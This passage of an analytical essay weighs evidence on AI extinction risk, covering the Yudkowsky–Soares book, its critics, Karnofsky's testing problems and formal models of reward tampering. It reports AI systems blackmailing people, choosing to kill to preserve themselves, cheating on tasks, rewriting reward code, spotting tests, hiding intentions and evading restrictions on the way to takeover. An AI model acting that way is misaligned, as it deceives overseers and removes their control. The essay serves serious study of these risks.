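Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a good argument for assigning probabilities to near-term claims. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree, since they support forecasts of AI milestones that are meaningfully defined. They point out that Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96 per cent probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Hickman's argument is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to credit those who were right.

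Aryeh Englander, who read the essay on the blog then called AI Snake Oil, gave a sharper reply, pointing out that uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about probability with no reference class or theory to support it. They answer in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

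The three-way argument also has a gap, because it assumes each route must work alone. The asteroid estimate, which they accept, combines data on past impacts with physics. Researchers can similarly gather some evidence on individual steps in the argument for AI catastrophe, such as whether systems resist shutdown, and use judgement for the rest. The resulting estimate won't be precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from the least tested steps. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply to today's systems and not the ones people fear.

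Another reader of the essay asked what the probability of catastrophe is conditional on. For an asteroid, the baseline is the risk if no one tries to deflect it. AI has no natural baseline without precautions, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A government choosing a policy needs estimates of the risk with and without that policy, and the single numbers reported in surveys are neither.

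### Acting on weak evidence

Governments have to decide what to do even if the probabilities are this unreliable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals already work this way, treating many people for heart attacks they aren't having in order to miss very few real ones. Criminal courts would rather risk acquitting the guilty, because convicting the innocent is the worse mistake.

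Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true figure was about one in 100. For AI that threatens the whole species, he suggests a crude upper limit of one in 10 million, about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. He concludes that setting aside the concerns requires an exceedingly strong case, and criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing them as fearmongering.

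The principle is a sound guide to what deserves attention. But any argument that the risk from AI is below one in 10 million has a much larger chance than that of being mistaken, so no evidence could show that AI meets Price's limit. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a version of Pascal's wager, in which a large enough disaster justifies any policy, however unlikely the disaster is.

Both concerns become more manageable when one asks about a particular policy, as with imported plants. Let D be the damage of a catastrophe, C the cost of a policy and r the share of the risk it removes. The policy is worth its cost when

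p × r × D > C, or p > C/(rD)

If independent audits cost a ten-thousandth of D and remove a tenth of the risk, they are worthwhile when p is above 0.1 per cent. If a long halt to AI development costs a hundredth of D and removes half the risk, it is worthwhile only when p is above 2 per cent. With these invented figures, the median superforecaster of 2022 should favour audits but not the halt, and the median expert should favour both. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap policy without justifying an expensive one, provided that someone has good reason to believe the values of C and r.

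Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a similar distinction in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation favours inaction, partly because AI companies control much of the evidence and partly because unprecedented harms are the hardest to study. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. In *Smokescreen* (2025), Hiscott makes the same case by comparison with tobacco companies, which spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. She would require developers to register their models, document risks and report on precautions. She compares such rules to nutrition labels, which cost a manufacturer much less than a ban on an ingredient.

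People who want stricter standards also have a legitimate worry. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) compares the models behind *AI 2027* to rival politicians' budgets for a railway, where each side adjusts the passenger numbers until the result supports its view. The post argues that drastic action on AI needs high-quality studies that other studies have confirmed. One commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that being familiar doesn't make it better supported by evidence. The post's author answered that the money could go to causes with strong evidence. That is a fair point about charity, but a weaker one about regulation, because a government doesn't save more lives elsewhere by leaving AI alone.

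Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the other side of the debate, also takes the worry seriously. It compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because admitting everything would make the system easier to abuse. This can cause long delays. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a consensus. But a government willing to act on speculative arguments might be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. The blog still warns that waiting for the usual standard of evidence could be fatal with AI. It expresses hope that researchers can agree faster than they did on climate, because they keep getting new systems to study.

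How fast they can do so depends partly on what companies disclose. Mother Jones reported that, after METR's report on Anthropic, a sceptic of the intelligence explosion said the report was "missing too much", and Cotra, who fears such an explosion, asked for far more and better evidence. Naam relied mainly on figures from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not published comparable ones. A rule requiring companies to give independent researchers this data would help to test both Naam's view and Kokotajlo's, and it could be adopted without agreement on a probability of extinction.

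## Whether any observation could refute the extinction claim

Most people who forecast an AI catastrophe give it a probability, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are nearly certain of it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) makes the extinction claim, that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. The prediction is conditional and has no date, so nobody can score it like a forecast for 2027. Some critics think there is no other way to test it.

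### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares make much of their case through parables and don't number their premises. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can reward the behaviour they want, but with today's methods they can't choose the aims that a system develops.
2. Its aims will almost certainly differ from what people want, in ways nobody can predict.
3. Almost any such aim, if a superintelligence pursued it hard enough, would leave no room for people.
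4. A superintelligence could kill everyone, and nobody could stop it.
5. Developers can't solve this by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first failure of a system that powerful.
6. If anyone builds superintelligence in this way, everyone will therefore die.

The first premise goes further than the usual argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a version of the usual argument that begins with the difficulty of saying what one wants. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would fail even with a perfectly worded wish, because training wouldn't make the system want what they had wished for.

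Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it didn't make people want as many descendants as possible. It gave them tastes that used to help them survive, such as a taste for sugar and fat, and people with modern technology satisfy these tastes with ice cream. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could not have predicted ice cream, or the peacock's tail. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that its outputs score slightly better. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce aims that go with high scores in training but lead to different results once the system has more power.

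The fifth premise depends on a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its aims, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's method is closer to theology than to science. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and open by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory of training that also makes predictions about systems people can already study, which they say the book doesn't provide. They don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. By their count, the book's main chapter on misalignment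 spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research on real systems.

They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain any result afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models or predict that making them friendly would be fairly easy, but now say their theory was always compatible with both. The book discounts friendly behaviour because developers trained the models until they produced it. Barnett and his co-authors reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might equally be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

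They object to the evolution analogy because natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it is more like human learning. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. In that case, they write, "You do get what you train for."

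Some academics make a broader version of the charge. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that people can judge how plausible the futures in these papers are but can't prove or disprove them. They searched for papers in September 2024, a year before the book came out, so their conclusion is about the field as a whole.

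### The replies

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint about testing in the online supplement to their book. They suggest that anyone who finds their demands unscientific should talk to engineers who design space probes. These engineers can't fully test a probe in the conditions it will meet, but they sometimes succeed on the first try because they have strong theories. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers have no comparable theory and so have no right to expect the same success. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of a post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, quotes the supplement at length.

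This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a problem must be testable to be real. But a lack of theory is a better reason to doubt that a system will be safe than to be nearly certain that it will kill everyone. The supplement addresses this in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, which argues that the details of the distant future are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that some spacefaring species will eventually use most of the matter in the universe. In the same way, a beginner can expect to lose to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves. But the beginner's confidence comes from the program's record against other players, and superintelligence has no such record.

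Another page of the supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, treats disagreement among experts as evidence about the field. Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Experts in a mature field don't usually disagree this much about what a machine will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to physicists who can grow ever larger bombs without knowing how they work. They accept that the disagreement doesn't prove their thesis. It counts against confidence that superintelligence would be safe, and it seems to count equally against confidence that superintelligence would be fatal.

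Others have defended the evolution analogy. A reader of a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that developers adjust all those connections using a simple scoring rule, which they often choose by trial and error, and that a genome could easily encode such a rule. Being able to change every connection is different from knowing which ones to change. The reply shows that gradient descent isn't automatically precise, but it leaves out the training data, which demonstrate the desired behaviour in far more detail than natural selection could. Researchers can measure how well that behaviour carries over to new situations, so neither side needs to rely on the analogy.

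The same reader defended arguing from logic alone. The reader is right that if a danger follows from sound premises, we don't need to have seen it to believe it. But the second premise is about what training does to a network, and logic can't establish that.

Barnett and his co-authors also point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no present system could take over or survive without people, so even one that wanted to would have no reason to try. On this view, the theory predicts that we would see no plots from present systems. The reply is reasonable, but it rules out one of the observations that might have counted against the theory.

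### Two complaints about testing

The extinction claim is falsifiable in principle, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence with methods like today's and people were still alive and in charge a century later. But Yudkowsky and Soares would still need to say how long people must survive for the claim to count as refuted. Otherwise, a defender could always answer that the system was waiting for a better moment.

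Testing the extinction claim directly would require building the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares warn against, and if they are right, nobody would survive to record the result. The physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere faced the same difficulty, but they could calculate the answer without detonating one.

The more serious complaint is that the theory behind the extinction claim forbids nothing that anyone could observe beforehand. Probability theory helps to show when this complaint is fair. Let T be the theory that training produces aims people wouldn't want, and let M be the discovery of misbehaviour that T would explain. Then

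P(T) = P(T|M) P(M) + P(T|not M) P(not M)

The probability someone gives the theory before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding misbehaviour would raise the theory's probability, finding none must lower it. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule in a 2007 essay. So if he and Soares count blackmail by a model as evidence for their theory, they must count good behaviour as some evidence against it.

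They can treat good behaviour as weak evidence without contradicting themselves. Suppose a reader gives T a 50 per cent probability, and a search for misbehaviour has a 20 per cent chance of finding some if T is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. Finding some raises the probability of T to 80 per cent, while finding none lowers it only to about 46 per cent. Ten independent searches that all found nothing would lower it to about 15 per cent. But millions of friendly conversations with the same model are not independent, since one hidden flaw or one successful disguise would affect them all.

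In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak asked whether any evidence from current systems would change the minds of people who agree with the book. One commenter offered two examples: almost no failures on safety tests that are within a model's abilities, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. The commenter said these results would shift their view substantially but probably not overturn it. Another commenter warned against the first example, because a falling failure rate looks like progress even if the underlying problem remains. Both examples are at least definite observations, but they came from a reader, and Yudkowsky and Soares would answer the complaint better by committing to such a list themselves.

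### Whether there is only one try

Barnett and his co-authors think that developers will be able to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. They point out that language models became much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also doubt that there is a sharp line between "before" and "after". They expect AI systems to spend time in a middle range, like Microsoft, which can't easily be shut off but can't take over the world. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, Checkpoints for Intervention, as one of the three most popular arguments against worrying about extinction.

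The supplement answers with a story about Bob, a co-worker you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could test him first as mock dictator of your town, but he would know the townspeople were watching and could still overpower him. His good behaviour there wouldn't tell you much about what he would do with an army.

Barak replies that in practice there would be many Bobs. They would start as interns, then manage teams, and perhaps later run a town and a province. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak accepts that AI could end in catastrophe, but expects people to see many increasingly large failures first.

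One commenter in that discussion used a simple mathematical model to show how gradual progress could still end abruptly. In the model, an AI system's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the estimate reaches 23 per cent. Its operators see nothing wrong for 22 days. A careful company might trick the system into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18. The company would learn something valuable, but would run an 18 per cent risk of losing control.

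Barak answered that there will be many copies of each system, and some would probably give themselves away. If each of 1,000 copies had a one in a thousand chance of acting too early, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent. But identical copies are likely to reason alike, so if one decides to wait, the others may too.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book critically, identified the main point of disagreement in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review. It is whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. Another way to put the argument, which a participant in Barak's discussion suggested, is that people can succeed many times but lose only once. If each generation of systems strong enough to take over has a chance f of doing so, the chance of surviving n generations is

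P(survival) = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each generation, the chance of surviving 20 generations is about 12 per cent. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance of survival is about 81 per cent however many generations follow. Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn but also more chances to fail, so it helps only if they learn fast enough to reduce the risk as the systems grow stronger.

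Barak expects serious failures to become visible well before a fatal one, and this can be tested. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, fit that expectation. They also fit a more pessimistic comment in the same discussion, that developers patch each failure without fixing the underlying problem. Researchers could compare the two views by checking whether a fix for one model also prevents related failures in the next.

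### Four reasons to distrust a good result

Both sides use evidence from weak systems to reach conclusions about strong ones. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave four reasons an AI system could pass its tests and still be dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky calls one obstacle to testing AI safety the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed an elaborate doping programme. If developers train a system not to deceive them and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or just harder to catch. One reply is that researchers can look for evidence beyond behaviour. Investigators caught Armstrong largely through his team-mates' testimony, and researchers may be able to detect deception by studying what happens inside a network. So far they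 can do this only partly, and a method that works on one model may fail on a more capable one.

The King Lear problem is that an AI system might behave well only while people have power over it. Lear's two elder daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom, then turned on him once they had it. Researchers can stage opportunities to seize power and penalise systems that take them. But current models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a chance to take over the world is harder to stage convincingly than a chance to cheat on a coding task.

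The lab mice problem is that the systems available for study may lack the abilities that would make future ones dangerous, just as a mouse is an imperfect stand-in for a human patient. When Karnofsky wrote, few systems could deceive people well enough to be worth studying. He expected this to change, and it has. Models have since blackmailed fictional managers and cheated on real tasks.

There may still be a gap between the systems researchers can catch and those capable of takeover. A commenter in Barak's discussion imagined that every misaligned system above some level of ability, X, could reliably hide its intentions, but that takeover required a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch only systems below X, which are by definition bad at hiding, and would have to hope that their methods still worked at Y. The commenter suggested creating misaligned systems that are more willing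 to take risks, since these would be easier to catch and study.

Karnofsky compared the last problem to first contact with extraterrestrials. Nobody has met anything far more intelligent than people, so methods that work on human-level systems might fail without warning on superhuman ones. Barak would reply that the change won't happen all at once, because each generation of AI will be only somewhat stronger than the last. Predicting one generation ahead is safer, but small errors can accumulate over many generations, and researchers may have little time to study each one if AI begins to speed up its own development.

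The problems Karnofsky describes weaken the evidence for safety without providing evidence of danger. Armstrong's clean tests weren't evidence that he had cheated, even though they didn't prove his innocence. Karnofsky was unsympathetic to high confidence either way about how systems far beyond human ability would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares need their second premise to conclude from an unreliable test that extinction is nearly certain.

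### Two theories of what training produces

The supplement lists six kinds of behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares think support that premise:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had written.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
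- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their theory of "alien drives" predicts these behaviors. Barnett and colleagues claim that a theory of "human drives" predicts them too, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and admire Hitler. S.K. disagrees, pointing out that some models have developed an obsession with spirals that nobody can easily explain. S.K. adds that Grok was only instructed not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler.

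Each side can claim the list as support for its theory because neither said beforehand what its theory ruled out. The table shows one way to turn the two theories into predictions about the next generation of systems. Neither side has endorsed these predictions, but they follow fairly naturally from what each has written.

| What researchers could look for | Alien drives | Human drives | Do they differ? |
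|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly behaviour in ordinary conversation | Common | Common | No |
| Flattery when training rewards users' approval | Common | Common | No |
| Blackmail or killing to avoid replacement, in scenes unlike any human story | Continues | Mostly disappears | Yes |
| Cheating after developers train against the known methods | New kinds of cheating appear | Cheating also falls on tasks outside the training | Yes |
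| Extreme reactions to small changes in instructions | Often unlike anything a person would do | Resemble a person playing a part | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Obsessions nobody trained for, including ones that draw in vulnerable users | Become more common or stranger | Have a source in the training text | Yes |

Examples of the behaviours in the first two rows can't distinguish between the theories, however many people collect, because seeing a behaviour that both theories make equally likely leaves their relative probability unchanged. Even if each item on the list were 1.2 times as likely under alien drives, all six together would favour that theory by a factor of only about three (1.2⁶). This calculation assumes that the items are independent and that nobody picked them because they fitted.

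The evidence on the other rows is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that models often disobeyed direct commands not to blackmail people or leak secrets, so the behaviour wasn't just a misunderstanding, but people disobey orders too. According to *Root-Cause Analysis* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch article, Anthropic later traced the blackmail to fiction about evil AI in the training data and fixed the behaviour. If the digest is accurate, the blackmail came from human text, which favours human drives. The spirals favour alien drives unless someone finds a source for them in the training text.

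Cheating is weaker support for Yudkowsky and Soares than it looks, because AI researchers had known about it for decades. A reader of the reposted essay by Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. In 2004 a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. Cheating would be more distinctive evidence if it kept returning in new forms after developers had trained against it.

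A clear win for either theory would still not settle the extinction claim. Another reader called alien preferences a red herring, because a single human with overwhelming power might also be disastrous. Barnett and his co-authors argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept AI systems with similar morals. S.K. replies that human drives didn't stop Germans from supporting the Nazis, and that one superintelligent person couldn't wipe out humanity and rebuild civilisation alone. The book's near-certainty depends on the premise that good aims are almost impossible to instil, and a win for the human-drives theory would refute that premise. A case for concern would remain, but it would have to rest on an estimated probability.

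### Checking the premises against the record

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) took a more direct approach, checking the premises behind both *AI 2027* and the book against the record of 2023 to 2025. He divided the argument into three steps (an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment) and concluded in November 2025 that nobody had observed any of them.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. El Louadi found that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds and that people had made every major advance. Progress was also becoming more expensive, as annual spending on research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU,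 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. On the other two links, he found no sign of strategic awareness in AI systems and wrote that standard techniques were reducing catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude each year.

Some of this evidence was weak even then. No model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical. But Good's argument was about a machine that could already outdo human designers, and nobody had one. Without such a machine, an explosion was unlikely whether Good was right or wrong, so its absence for most of those sixty years is little evidence about his theory.

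Events since then have weakened the first finding most. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. This is the kind of acceleration that El Louadi said the record lacked, though it is still far from a machine redesigning itself without help. His finding on strategic awareness also needs qualifying, since the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated with one another, though apparently mainly because of an evaluation. The third finding has held up better. Incidents have become more serious as agents have gained more freedom, but nobody has shown that misalignment is impossible to correct, or seen a system try to kill everyone.

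El Louadi claims to have refuted each link in the extinction argument empirically, but he also says that the danger of misaligned superintelligence, unlike present harms, isn't falsifiable by ordinary scientific standards. These claims conflict, because a link that evidence can refute is falsifiable. His first two findings needed revising within a year, which suggests that observation can test at least those links. Nobody has found a comparable way to test the remaining step, the inference from the behaviour of systems that people can still switch off to the aims of one that they can't.

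## Studying superintelligence without building it

Researchers have no superintelligence to observe, so they have tried other approaches. Some work out what physics would allow, or prove theorems about idealised agents. Others look for a way that AI could cause extinction, or have people act out a small part of a possible future and record how they behave.

### What physics allows

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman asked whether anyone could write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. The pages would have to shrink 25,000 times in each direction. He calculated that the smallest printed dot would still be about 32 atoms across, which left plenty of room to form it. The laws of physics allowed this, although no laboratory could do it at the time. In 2007 Israeli scientists fitted the entire Hebrew Bible onto an area smaller than a pinhead.

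*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives Feynman's talk as an example of exploratory engineering. The engineer Eric Drexler coined the term for using established science to show what a device could do before anyone can build it. He applied the method to machines with molecular parts, most fully in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler only had to show that some design would work, so he could pick a clumsy one and leave generous margins for error. A sound argument of this kind gives a lower bound on what such machines could do, because later engineers could do at least as well.

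Spaceflight is the clearest success. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. With exhaust at 3 kilometres a second, m₀/m₁ has to be about 23, so fuel must make up about 96 per cent of the rocket. That is very hard to achieve in one piece, but a rocket can drop its empty tanks on the way up. Anyone who trusted Newton's mechanics could therefore work out that spaceflight was possible, more than fifty years before Sputnik. They could not have worked out who would get there first, or that Sputnik would ride on a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

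Drexler's own proposals are less settled. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that tools for placing single atoms would be too bulky and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such tools, and that living cells already assemble large molecules. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately his machines would work. Nobody has built one since, but this doesn't refute his claim that they are possible, because that claim doesn't say when they would be built. To refute it, a critic would have to find an error in the physics or chemistry.

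For AI, the closest argument to a bound of this kind starts from the human brain, which runs a mind on about 20 watts. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to about 120 metres a second, and along optical fibres at about 200 million. If thinking is a kind of computation, physics seems to allow machines that think as well as people but much faster. Some philosophers reject the auxiliary assumption that thinking is computation. Even if it holds, the argument doesn't show how to build such a machine or what goals it would have.

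Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to learn about behaviour as well, and acknowledged that this stretched Drexler's definition. They drew on work about AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every universe that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so one that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI discards the universes that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Running AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on versions that need only a finite amount.

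In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own reward signal. Rats did something similar in experiments in the 1950s, pressing a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains even instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depended on people for its rewards would try to replace those people with something more reliable. There may be ways to avoid this. Hibbard found that an agent would leave its reward signal alone if it had some prior knowledge of its environment and judged outcomes by its own model of the world instead of by a reward.

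These predictions have proofs, but the proofs apply only to agents that maximise reward, and Turner has argued that trained systems generally don't. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also accept that AIXI may not lead to human-level AI. They compare the results to a 1973 article by Butler Lampson, which described how a program might leak the data it handles and so gave computer security researchers a problem to work on.

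Thirteen years after Ring and Orseau's proof, researchers at Anthropic led by Carson Denison looked for this behaviour in language models. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14 per cent). Real systems can therefore do what the theory described, but the kind of agent in the proof would have done it nearly every time.

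### A model rich enough to be useful

Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson asked what a mathematical model would need before anyone could use it to judge the risk of extinction. Their paper, *Extinction Risks from AI*, starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They define Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true, but set out a typical argument for it:

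1. People can't specify what they value perfectly, because it is hard to define ideas like happiness or being alive in physical terms.
2. An imperfect goal gives an AI system reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions on what the system may do would fail if it were powerful enough.

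They illustrate the last premise with an imagined robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk or use a trick nobody had foreseen.

Kovarik and his co-authors explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says that it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. A model in which the Moon stays still cannot settle this disagreement, however accurate it is in other ways. A useful model has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time, though even these may not be enough. The Moon takes about an hour to move its own width, so a model that leaves out its diameter could give the wrong answer about a near miss.

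They use the same reasoning to derive conditions for a model of AI risk. The toy example behind the shutdown theorem shows how demanding these conditions are. In this example, an agent either shuts down, or continues and then chooses among A, B and C.

| What the model needs | The shutdown toy case |
|---|---|
| Its designers tried to represent the real situation | Partly: it represents a choice about shutdown and little else |
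| The things people care about are not basic units of the model | No: each outcome is a bare label with a value |
| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | No: the agent can only move between states |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | No: the model contains no people |
| It includes at least one way round restrictions, such as persuading others, making copies, tampering with the restriction or surprising the designer | No |
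| Experts can find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal | Yes: continuing is best in 18 of 24 cases |

The last condition, FS, differs from the others because a model can fail it and still be useful for experiments, though not for rigorous proofs. The real world meets every condition except FS.

The condition about extinction rules out many environments that researchers already use. If no outcome in a model represents extinction, the absence of extinction in it is no evidence of safety. In the racing game *Coast Runners*, for example, an AI system learned to drive its boat in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The game shows how an agent can surprise its designers, but its worst possible outcome is a crash, which might represent the death of the boat's captain but not of everyone.

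A rough count shows why rich models are hard to solve. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved a two-player form of poker with about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, which took 4,800 processors 68 days. A hypothetical world of 100 parts, each of which an agent can either leave alone or dismantle, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. That is about four trillion times as many as the poker game has. Each additional part doubles the number, and 100 parts are far too few to represent a person.

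However, a large number of states doesn't always prevent a proof. A theorem about triangles, for example, covers infinitely many triangles. Kovarik and his co-authors argue only that each condition seems to make a model more complex, so someone may still find a simple model that meets all the conditions. They therefore write that extinction by AI "might be" invisible to existing scientific methods. The method needed may not have been invented yet, just as calculus may not have been in their story about Alice and Bob.

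Their condition about solving the model may also be stricter than necessary. Turner and colleagues proved a result about most optimal strategies without working out each one. LA-602 didn't calculate exactly how hot air behaves either, since an upper limit on the energy gained was enough. Someone might similarly prove that every system of a certain kind stays below some level of danger, without finding the best strategy for any of them.

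Kovarik and his co-authors also concede that researchers might split the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model, much as biologists tested the fears about engineered microbes link by link. One such model already exists, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studied what happens when a goal leaves out something people value. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that people have 30 units of resources to divide among three things, and that their wellbeing is

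W = √x + √y + √z

The example starts with x = 5, y = 5 and z = 20, which gives W = 8.9, and an AI system is told to increase x and y. It takes resources from z, which helps people at first, because W rises to 9.5 when all three equal 10. But the system has no reason to stop there, so it continues until x = 15, y = 15 and z = 0, and W falls to 7.7, below where it started. If z is something people can't live without, such as breathable air, they die.

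This supports the second and third premises, but only by assuming that nobody stops the system, which is the subject of the fourth premise. The premises may not be independent either. People also have to specify restrictions, and if they can't specify their values without leaving loopholes, they may not be able to specify restrictions without them. The three authors acknowledge this connection.

They also concede that the hypothesis concerns goals pursued to an extreme that may be unachievable in practice. They mention that a quantitative version would specify how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster, but they don't attempt one. For a government deciding which systems to allow, that number would matter more than the result at the extreme.

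Other work uses formal models for a more modest purpose. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. An indicator that rises with the risk is useful even if nobody can calculate the risk itself. But someone still has to show that AI systems resemble those populations in the relevant ways, and the comparison with introduced species gave reasons to doubt that they do.

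### RAND's search for a route to extinction

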